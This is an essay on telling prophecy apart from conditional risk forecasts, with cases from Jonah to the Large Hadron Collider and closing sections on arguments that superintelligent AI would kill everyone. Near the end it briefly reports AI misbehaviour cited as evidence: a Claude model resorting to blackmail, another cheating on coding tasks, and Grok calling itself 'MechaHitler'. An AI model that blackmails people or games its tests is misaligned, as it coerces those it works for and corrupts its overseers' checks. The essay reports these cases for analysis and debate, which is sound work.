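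A prophecy can be conditional even when it states no condition. In the Book of Jonah, God sends Jonah to the Assyrian city of Nineveh with the message "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown". Much like Harold Camping's announcement, it gives a date and no conditions. But the king puts on sackcloth and orders everyone to fast, including the animals, in case God changes his mind, and God does. Jonah is furious, and complains that he had tried to run away because he always knew God was merciful. Both he and the king had understood that God might spare the city.

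Jeremiah 18 makes the condition explicit. Jeremiah watches a potter rework a spoiled pot, and God tells him that if a nation gives up its evil ways after God has announced its destruction, he will relent. Likewise, a nation that turns to evil forfeits the good he promised it. In Jeremiah 26, when priests want Jeremiah put to death for prophesying against Jerusalem, some elders defend him by citing Micah, who had prophesied that the city would become a heap of ruins. King Hezekiah had listened and God had spared the city, and the elders did not think this made Micah a false prophet.

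Deuteronomy 18 has a stricter test, which Jonah would fail: a prophet whose announcement does not come true was not speaking for God. A believer who accepts both chapters has to decide which prophecies carry an unstated condition, and can avoid admitting that a prophecy failed by deciding this after the date has passed. Jonah's and Jeremiah's warnings are still prophecies, because they claim to come from God, but they take the conditional form that Popper associated with science.

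*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, opens with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over". Ehrlich then predicted unconditionally that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He knew the difference between conditional and unconditional claims, since elsewhere in the book he offered scenarios as aids to thinking about the future.

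Famines on that scale never came. Human Progress (2023), in a hostile essay on Ehrlich and Yudkowsky, notes that the world's population has grown from three and a half billion to more than eight billion since 1968, and that agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled. The case closely fits Popper's complaint, because Ehrlich extended a trend and new varieties of wheat and rice changed the conditions behind it. Unforeseeable discovery only partly excuses the error, since farmers in Mexico, India and Pakistan were already growing the new wheat when the book came out.

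In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), Stephen O'Leary, an American scholar of rhetoric, called these two ways of telling the story tragic and comic apocalypse. In the tragic version, good and evil are clearly divided and events follow a preordained course. In the comic version, people make mistakes and may learn from them, and the future is still open. "Comic" refers to the kind of play in which fools come to their senses, not to humor.

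O'Leary's distinction between tragic and comic warnings does not match the one between religion and science. Jonah's story is comic, while Ehrlich's first page is tragic. The rest of Ehrlich's book is more mixed, because he campaigned for population control, which would make no sense if he thought the outcome was fixed. The form of a warning is therefore poor evidence of whether its author relied on revelation or data, but better evidence of what the author thinks people can still do.

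### Speaking as if doom were certain

Some philosophers have defended presenting disaster as certain, on the grounds that this is the best way to prevent it. The German philosopher Hans Jonas, who worked on the ethics of technology, wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He argued that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

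His friend Günther Anders put the idea in a parable, which Dupuy retells. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in, so he dresses in sackcloth, as if in mourning. A crowd gathers to ask who has died. He tells them that many people have died and that they are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." He is mourning them today because nobody will be left to do it after the flood. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

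Dupuy turned the parable into a theory that he calls enlightened doomsaying. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People fail to prevent catastrophes they know about because they do not believe what they know.
2. They do not believe it because they picture the future as a branching tree, in which some branches avoid the catastrophe. Shores, in *Diabolical Diagramming*, emphasises this step: as long as people think they may be on a safe branch, they do not feel that drastic action is urgent.
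3. They will believe in the catastrophe only if they think of it as real, as part of a future that is already fixed.
4. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should therefore speak of it as something that is going to happen, and get people to look back on it from the time after.

Dupuy supports the first step with the example of climate change, which scientists had publicly warned about for more than 25 years with little effect. He also cites Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform, and quoted an old German saying that things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist.

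If the future is fixed and includes the flood, the carpenter is wasting his time. If he can make the prophecy false, the future was not fixed and Noah was wrong to say it was. Dupuy grants that prevention is impossible in the prophet's kind of time, and he calls this difficulty the Jonah paradox, after both the prophet and Hans Jonas, in a passage that Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* quotes. He responds that an event becomes necessary only once it has happened. When Oedipus kills his father at the crossroads, for example, the killing looks in hindsight like both an accident and fate. But if the catastrophe is not yet necessary, people can still avoid it, as believers in the branching tree already thought, so Dupuy's reply saves prevention by giving up the fixed future that was supposed to motivate it.

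The third step is also a claim about psychology, and there is little evidence for it. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down. Missouri's homeowners spent millions in response to a forecast that gave a probability of only 50%. The correlation Billet found between belief in divine control and weaker support for prevention also counts against Dupuy. Even the carpenter in the parable wants to make the flood "become false", so he evidently has in mind a possible future without a flood.

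A warner can escape the contradiction by stating a probability that allows for the audience's reaction. Suppose a catastrophe has a 60% chance of happening if people hear that there is no danger, and a 10% chance if they hear that it is certain and do everything they can. Suppose also that the risk falls steadily between those extremes as the announced probability *a* rises. The actual probability is then

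$$0.6 - 0.5a$$

and it equals the announced one when *a* is 40%. Anyone who announces 0% or 100% makes the forecast wrong by announcing it, but 40% remains correct after everyone has heard it. Herbert Simon, the economist, proved in 1954 that a pollster can in principle publish an election forecast that stays accurate in this way, as long as voters' reactions vary continuously with the published figure. It is simpler to announce both the 60% and the 10%. That also tells people how much their efforts would achieve, which neither the 40% nor a cry of certain doom does.

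### When people heed a warning

Dupuy notes that radio stations broadcast traffic warnings partly to keep drivers off the busiest roads. If enough drivers listen, the road stays clear and the warning looks mistaken. Dupuy thinks everyone who warns of a catastrophe faces the same problem. Nobody thanks them if it happens, and people laugh at them if it doesn't, without considering that the warning may have prevented it. Jonas thought it would be the height of injustice to mock the alarmists afterwards, and wrote that "to have been wrong may have been their merit".

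When a conditional warning is followed by no catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it depends on whether people acted. Suppose a warner gives a catastrophe a 90% chance if people do nothing and a 5% chance if they act, while a sceptic gives it no chance either way. If people do nothing and no catastrophe follows, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the warner is right, rather than the sceptic, by 0.1, which is strong evidence against the warner. If people act and no catastrophe follows, it multiplies those odds by 0.95, which is almost no evidence against the warner. This second outcome does not show that the warner was right either, because the sceptic also expected no catastrophe.

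Anyone who counts up failed prophecies therefore needs to know what people did after hearing them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, resource depletion and overpopulation among the dooms that were supposed to destroy civilisation and have not, and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses exceeds the supply. It may well. But governments also signed arms-control treaties and passed clean-air laws, so some items on the list could be warnings that worked. (The essay does grant that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately.)

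The warning about the ozone layer is probably the clearest example of one that worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases. A NASA-led simulation published in 2009 suggested that without limits, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. The averted catastrophe is credible because researchers had measured the chemistry and observed the early damage before the treaty took effect.

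Failed prophets can make the same excuse without any such evidence. It holds only if people did what the warner wanted, early enough and on a large enough scale to make the difference. Ehrlich's prediction fails this test. He had said that crash programmes would not prevent the famines, and he favoured reducing births instead. China introduced its one-child policy only around 1980, when the decade he had written about was over, and India's campaign of forced sterilisation in the mid-1970s came too late to free up much food. Population went on growing and the famines still didn't come, so the danger was smaller than he had said. The people of Nineveh repented well within the forty days, but no one can find out what would have happened to the city if they hadn't.

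### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional claim, and the full version inside adds more conditions. They predict that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). This leaves three ways to avoid the predicted outcome: nobody builds superintelligence, somebody builds it by very different methods, or somebody builds it after people have come to understand AI much better.

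The near-certainty is in the "then" part, and it depends on claims about how AI systems work and what they could do, which need evidence of their own. The overall chance of the catastrophe depends on the "if" part as well. Let *B* mean that somebody builds superintelligence under the conditions in the book, and *D* that everyone dies as a result. Then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid B) \times P(B)$$

Suppose *P*(*D* | *B*) is 95%. If there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it, the overall probability is 47.5%. If there is only a 5% chance, because governments have agreed to stop, the overall probability falls to 4.75%. Two people could agree about every technical question in the book and still give overall probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, because one trusts treaties more.

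People who give the same overall probability of extinction may also disagree about how likely superintelligence is to be built and how dangerous it would be. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of the development of AI smarter than humans. This estimate is unconditional, so it combines the chance that such AI is built with the chance that it causes extinction if built. Someone who put these chances at 53% and 95% would arrive at about 50%, and so would someone who put them at 91% and 55%. The first person has good reason to campaign against building superintelligence at all. The second thinks somebody will almost certainly build it, and may do more good by working to make it safe.

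Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also says 50%, but his estimate is conditional. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, and that he wants them to pause the development of better algorithms until safety work has caught up. If there were a 60% chance that they pressed ahead, and the risk otherwise were 10%, the overall probability would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. It would therefore be wrong to report that Irving and Christiano agree on even odds of doom, both because Christiano's estimate is conditional and because a disaster need not kill everyone.

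Unconditional figures like Irving's are not prophecies in Popper's sense. "There is a 50% chance that Y will happen" can mean that the chance is 50% whatever anyone does. More often it means that the forecaster has averaged over the various things people might do. Such a forecaster should change the figure when people change course.

Some recent forecasts of AI progress are conditional, like the IPCC's projections. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions", then discusses how to bring about a slowdown. If governments or companies slowed development and 2028 passed without superintelligence, the forecast would not have failed. Popper's warning about trends still applies, because the conditions behind the present rate of progress could also change for other reasons.

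### Idle conditions

A conditional prediction differs little from an unconditional one when the person making it expects the condition to be met anyway. As *P*(*B*), the probability of the condition, approaches 1, the overall probability of the outcome approaches the conditional probability, and "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" becomes hard to distinguish from "everyone will die".

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis concerns superintelligence that somebody builds with current techniques and current understanding. This condition can seem idle because they say, in a statement Kraus quotes, that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". But that statement is compatible with a live condition, since they could consistently expect people to build superintelligence eventually and hope that this happens only after people have learned how to do it safely. They propose an international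 treaty to monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

Yudkowsky had sounded very different three years before the book. On 1 April 2022 he announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity". He meant the date and title as jokes, but he was serious about the pessimism. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem (getting an AI's goals right) and that survival was "unattainable". He also wrote that restraint by the more careful companies would not help, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back,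 Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world a year or so later.

This is about as close as he comes to prophecy in Popper's sense, but he did not tell his readers to give up. He proposed that they measure dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so that every doubling of the odds counts equally, however small they are. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, one doubling of the odds raises it only to about 0.2%, but ten doublings raise it to about 50%. This measure would be useless to someone who believed that the end would come whatever anyone did.

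A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival, but objects that the slogan is demotivating and depressing. (In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win you the hand.) If many people react like this, it counts against Dupuy's theory that the certainty of doom will motivate them.

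A condition can be worth stating even when it is so likely to be met that it adds little to a forecast. A doctor who tells a patient "if you keep smoking, this will kill you" may be fairly sure that he will keep smoking, but she says "if" because he could stop. Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That could happen only if somebody built a dangerous AI in Roose's lifetime, so Yudkowsky must have thought this at least 99.5% likely. The condition "if somebody builds it" therefore added almost nothing to his forecast, which left at most a 0.5% chance for a treaty, a technical breakthrough and everything else that might save Roose.

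The conditional claim was useful as advice, at least to governments acting together. The 2022 post and the 2025 book are more consistent on this than they look. If every laboratory but one stops, the last one builds the dangerous system, so a single company's restraint hardly changes *P*(*B*), the probability that the system is built. A ban covering every laboratory could change it a great deal, which is why the 2025 book calls for a measure as drastic as worldwide monitoring of chips.

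Human Progress calls Yudkowsky and Ehrlich "fatalists" who think there is nothing to do but wait for death. The label fits Ehrlich's first page fairly well. The essay's evidence about Yudkowsky includes his statement that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone dies, but that prediction is conditional on someone building one. The essay also criticizes him for wanting governments to track sales of AI chips and bomb rogue data centres. A fatalist would have no reason to propose this, though people can reasonably find the proposal alarming.

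Popper's argument about discovery is a stronger objection to the 2022 post. Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity is not going to solve the alignment problem, which is a prediction about what researchers will fail to discover. The book's thesis avoids this objection because it describes what would happen if people built superintelligence with roughly the knowledge they have now, and makes no claim about what they will know later. The objection does apply to the 99.5% figure, which leaves very little room for future discoveries.

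Readers who accept a conditional claim still have to judge how likely its condition is, and they may not share the hopes of those who make the claim. The reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme, do not feel able to judge much of the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They agree that companies and governments are rushing recklessly to build it, but they are less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone can delay it everywhere until it is safe.

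## Mechanisms that can be tested before the event

Harold Camping's prophecy was much easier to refute than a careful estimate of a small risk. A century without a disaster is almost as likely if the chance of disaster is one in a thousand as if it is one in a million. Anyone who used falsifiability to tell prophecy from risk assessment would therefore mistake each for the other.

Under the strict test in Deuteronomy 18:22, which Jonah would fail, the event a prophet announces must happen. This test works well enough for someone who often predicts droughts and battles, but for the end of the world, the result comes too late to be useful. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic claims are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". A correct prediction is also not enough to vindicate a prophet, since Deuteronomy 13 warns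 against one whose sign comes true and who then tells people to worship other gods.

### Outcomes and links

A better marker is whether the causal explanation behind a warning includes steps that people, including some who do not share the conclusion, can check before the catastrophe. Camping, for example, multiplied 5, 10 and 17, which he took to stand for atonement, completeness and heaven, and squared the result to get 722,500. That is the number of days from 1 April AD 33, his date for the crucifixion, to 21 May 2011. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone can check it, but only someone who already accepts Camping's way of reading the Bible has any reason to think that 17 stands for heaven or that squaring the product gives the date of Judgment Day.

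People usually learn more when a link fails a test than when it passes. Suppose a story has five necessary links, and an outsider gives each a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The whole story then has a probability of about 3%, which rises to about 6% if a test confirms one link. If a test refutes one, the story no longer gives any reason to expect the catastrophe, though something else might still cause it.

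### The Jupiter Effect

In 1974 two astrophysicists, John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann, published *The Jupiter Effect*, a book that warned of a great earthquake in Los Angeles in 1982. Gribbin was an editor at the journal *Nature* when he had the idea. In BackStory's *Apocalyptic Folly*, a radio interview, he recalls reading a paper about tiny changes in the length of the day. Its authors remarked that of course nobody would suggest that the Sun causes earthquakes, and it occurred to him that somebody could. The book's story had these links:

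1. In 1982 all the planets line up on the same side of the Sun.
2. Their tides pull on the Sun and produce extra sunspots and eruptions.
3. The eruptions send more charged particles into Earth's atmosphere, where they shift large masses of air.
4. The moving air slightly changes the speed of Earth's rotation.
5. The change sets off the San Andreas fault.

Gribbin and Plagemann proposed a mechanism for the planets' effect on the Sun that other scientists could check, whereas astrologers give none for the planets' effect on people. The seismologist Charles Richter nonetheless called their theory "pure astrology in disguise", according to *The Jupiter Effect*, a column from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute.

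The first link could be checked with only a table of planetary positions. Regulus' *What About the "Superconjunction of 1982"* (1979), an article in a Canadian astronomy club's newsletter, reports that on 10 March 1982, when the planets would be closest together as seen from the Sun, they would be spread across 95 degrees, more than a quarter of a circle. The second link was also weak. The planets' combined tide on the Sun, which is 1.4 million kilometres across, would be about a millimetre high. The largest planets had been closer together in 1804, and the sunspot maximum then was exceptionally weak. Other researchers had calculated that planetary tides rise and fall in step with the sunspot cycle, but Okal and Anderson (1975), in *On the planetary theory of sunspots*, concluded that the calculation itself had produced the match.

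Scientists could also test directly whether earthquakes follow sunspots, without examining the steps in between. Regulus mentions two studies, of more than 9,000 and more than 12,000 earthquakes, that found no connection. Jean Meeus, a Belgian astronomer and the book's most persistent critic, pointed out that there were 40 major earthquakes in 1943, near a sunspot minimum, and only 25 in 1947, at a very high maximum.

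One check covered the whole chain from planets to earthquakes. *Chinese Records on the Correlation of Heliocentric Planetary Alignments and Earthquake Activities* (Ip, 1976) summarised a Chinese article that compared alignments with earthquake records from northern China going back to 780 BC. There had been 15 or 16 alignments, about 179 years apart. Of 125 strong earthquakes, only one, in 1624, came in an alignment year. Sixteen years is 0.6% of the roughly 2,750-year record, so chance alone would put about 0.7 of the 125 earthquakes in alignment years, close to the one observed. The record is strong evidence that alignments do not reliably cause earthquakes in northern China. It could not detect a doubling of the risk, which would have raised the expected number only to about 1.5. Ip admitted that the material was too sketchy for detailed study.

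Gribbin withdrew the theory well before 1982. Cudworth (1981), in *Earthquake Information*, dates the withdrawal to the June 1980 issue of the magazine *Omni*, and the Geophysical Institute cites another retraction in *New Scientist* that July, in which Gribbin said he had been "too clever by half". Kyle Cudworth, an astronomer, wrote to a journal for Christian scientists because people at his church were asking about the alignment. He could give them the reasons astronomers had given one another, because those reasons did not depend on anyone's views about the end times.

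The withdrawal was not straightforward. Governale (1982), a reporter for a student newspaper in Oregon, wrote that one of the authors had conceded in 1981 that sunspot activity had already peaked, but had suggested that he might have got the year wrong. EARTH Magazine's *Conjunction injunction* recounts that in April 1982 the two men published a sequel, which moved the effect back to 1980 and attributed the eruption of Mount St Helens to it. The eruption had already happened, so the new version predicted nothing that anyone could check in advance.

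Gribbin told BackStory that he and Plagemann had made the forecast more precise than they should have because they were writing a book. If they had said only that earthquakes were likelier in 1980–84 than in the previous four years, he said, "we would have been right. And nobody would have bought the book." But they would have been right by luck, since the planets would still have had nothing to do with it, and checking the outcome cannot reveal this kind of error. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planets and earthquakes* reported in 1980 that Meeus had made the same point, saying that an earthquake in 1982 would be a coincidence and prove nothing.

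*The Jupiter Effect* had testable links and was wrong. A warning with such links may be no more likely to be true than one without them, but outsiders can find out sooner if it is false, though they may not reach everyone who has heard the warning. The evangelical writer Hal Lindsey cited the book in support of his own prophecies in *The 1980s: Countdown to Armageddon*, which spent 20 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Some Jehovah's Witnesses once came to Gribbin's door and warned him about the Jupiter effect, and he told them that he had written the book and that it was wrong.

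### Collisions that nature had already run

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons and heavier nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. They thought it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, a "strangelet" (a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself), or a bubble of empty space in a lower-energy state, which would expand at the speed of light. It would have been irresponsible to test these fears by switching the machine on.

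Physicists used cosmic rays as a substitute for a direct test. These fast particles from space have always collided with the Earth, some of them at higher energies than the LHC can reach. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated for CERN that about 10<sup>17</sup> proton collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the planned life of the experiments. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, producing as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a similar figure of 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> such collisions over four billion years. If one LHC programme had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the planet, the Earth would have had only about a 1 in 22,000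 chance of surviving 100,000 of them.

This is a good argument, but physicists and philosophers found two weaknesses in it. The first is that nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth, so even if such disasters were common, every surviving observer would find none in their own planet's past. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that earlier safety arguments had overlooked this. They reasoned that if planets were destroyed often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

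The other weakness in the cosmic-ray argument is speed. A cosmic ray hits the Earth from outside, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and may fly straight through. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, and a new particle could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that an electrically charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would still stop inside the Earth or the Sun. A neutral one might pass through the Earth, but not through a much denser white dwarf or neutron star. If such black holes could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers observe many old ones.

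For strangelets, the reviewers pointed to the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from heavy cosmic rays. That argument assumed that collisions between iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays and on the Moon's surface, resemble collisions between the heavier gold or lead nuclei used in accelerators. An American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had since collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron, and the results fitted the same model as those for gold. In that model, a collision is far too hot for strangelets to form, much as a furnace is too hot for ice cubes. Ellis and colleagues added that the LHC's first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for a first test of whether the model still held at higher energies. The LHC Safety Assessment Group, to which they belonged, later reported that LHC data had strengthened the argument.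 This last check came near the start of the heavy-ion programme, but it was not strictly a test before the event, because it needed some of the collisions that people were worried about.

Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division, so they were hardly neutral. CERN's governing council did ask for an independent opinion, and the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* lists a separate panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. Someone who distrusts particle physicists as a group will not find this very reassuring, but can still look up the rate of cosmic rays and the ages of white dwarfs, which scientists measured for reasons unrelated to the safety review.

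### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had already been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in its safety case. Errors like this are the subject of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they say, the result is really the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let *C* mean that the catastrophe happens, *S* that the argument is sound, and *F* that it is flawed. Then

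$$P(C) = P(S) \times P(C \mid S) + P(F) \times P(C \mid F)$$

Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in ten thousand. The first term is then almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake. (Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both unknowns in their own example, which gives a total of about one in a million.)

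One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for RHIC had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

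Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error. They understood the physics but left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because his theory of heat did not include radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

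On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) notes that the helium flowed out much faster than in the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis. The accident had nothing to do with black holes, but it shows that competent people at the same laboratory could misjudge a worst case.

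The formula also shows that making a tiny probability even smaller barely changes the total. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Replacing one in a billion with 10<sup>-40</sup> in the example lowers the total by only about 1%. Adding a second, independent argument lowers it far more. If that argument also gives one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is still one in ten thousand, the total falls to 1.1 in a billion. This is why the black hole argument is stronger than any of its parts. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost at once, and the white dwarf evidence matters only if they don't. The layers are not fully independent, though,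 because the same community of physicists judged all of them.

The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculate that for the LHC, if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this risk must be below 0.15%. They call it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. That seems too severe, because most mistakes in a safety argument don't change the actual danger. The RHIC argument did have a gap, but after repairing it, Tegmark and Bostrom obtained a bound lower than the earlier strangelet analysis's two in a billion per year.

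A related objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. The formula can therefore justify a precaution only if there is a plausible explanation of how the harm would happen.

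The possibility that an argument is flawed also undermines prophets' claims to certainty. If an argument makes doom certain, and someone is 95% sure that the argument is sound, the probability of doom is about 95% plus whatever risk remains if the argument fails. To be certain of doom, they would have to be certain of the argument. For the same reason, Meeus went too far in giving the Jupiter effect a probability of exactly zero, though perhaps not by much.

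### Dangers without precedent

One objection to relying on testable links is that the most useful warnings concern dangers nobody has met before, which are the hardest to test. By the time every link has been checked, it may be too late to act. The philosopher Huw Price makes a version of this point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay prompted by the debate over AI. He says hospitals and airlines can learn from their accidents and write checklists, but people facing a novel risk can't learn by trial and error. He concludes that the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously, and that those who want to dismiss it should carry the burden of proof.

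Beard and colleagues quote Sagan as holding that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. This can be reconciled with Price's view, which it seems to contradict, because Sagan is talking about what to believe and Price about what to guard against. Someone can think a warning is probably false and still want to fund a test of it. When a link is untested, it makes more sense to test it than to panic or ridicule the warning.

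At least some of the steps leading to a predicted disaster can usually be tested beforehand. The claim that nothing can be tested until it's too late also protects false prophets from being checked. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model that predicts a rare disaster also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones. Beard and colleagues describe researchers who do something similar when they estimate the chance of an enormous solar flare or a biological attack from the record of smaller ones. This assumes that the pattern continues at sizes nobody has seen, and it can't be used for a danger that has no smaller version. Even then, someone warning of the danger can say which observation would show that their account was wrong, as the LHC's reviewers did with the first thousand collisions.

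Price's example of an unheeded warning is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. No shuttle had been lost in 24 earlier flights. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers, when the physicist Richard Feynman asked them afterwards, put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the risk was as low as the managers wanted, so the safe flights were almost no evidence of which figure was correct.

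Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, thought cold weather would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. They had inspected seals recovered from earlier flights, and the worst leak had followed the coldest launch. The evidence wasn't conclusive, because a warm launch had leaked too. The night before Challenger's launch, the engineers argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

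## Can the mechanism in AI catastrophe arguments be tested?

Thiokol's engineers could inspect seals from earlier flights, but nobody has built a superintelligence. People who warn about one therefore have to argue from theory and from existing, weaker systems, and critics say they rely far too much on theory. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone.

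In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in much more detail. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate human work, so, like the CERN staff who reviewed the LHC, they have an interest in the answer. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. They want a theory that makes clear predictions about today's systems, and they say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "only ever explains data after the fact". By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) or how easily companies would make such capable systems friendly, and maintained afterwards that their theory had been compatible with both.

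Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's argument closer to theology than to science. Believers in a flat Earth, they say, are wrong but at least reason from how the ground looks, while Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explain their concepts through parables, and allow only two outcomes, successful alignment or extinction.

Much of the dispute is about whether a chatbot's friendly behaviour is evidence of its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it says little about them, because developers trained the chatbot until it said friendly things. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. This comparison favours their side too much, because people know from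 experience with billions of coworkers that such poisonings are very rare, and they have no similar record for minds that companies produce by training.

Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory of "alien drives". Their online appendix lists cases such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, another Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and they say these are just what the theory predicts. Under Bayes' rule, one case of bad behaviour can count strongly for the theory while one well-behaved system counts only slightly against it, but many well-behaved systems can together count strongly against it. Suppose their theory gives each new AI system a 10% chance of behaving badly, and a rival theory gives it 1%. One case of bad behaviour multiplies the odds in favour of their theory by 10.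 One well-behaved system multiplies them by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, and twenty multiply them by about 0.15, if the cases are independent.

Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that the list supports the opposite theory, that AI has human drives. But if the list can count against the theory of "alien drives", that theory is falsifiable, and their objection on this point is really that its prediction turned out badly.

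### Predicting the end but not the path

One defence of Yudkowsky and Soares is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict the result. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a month-by-month account of how AI would win. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and we have no such record of contests between humanity and a more intelligent opponent.

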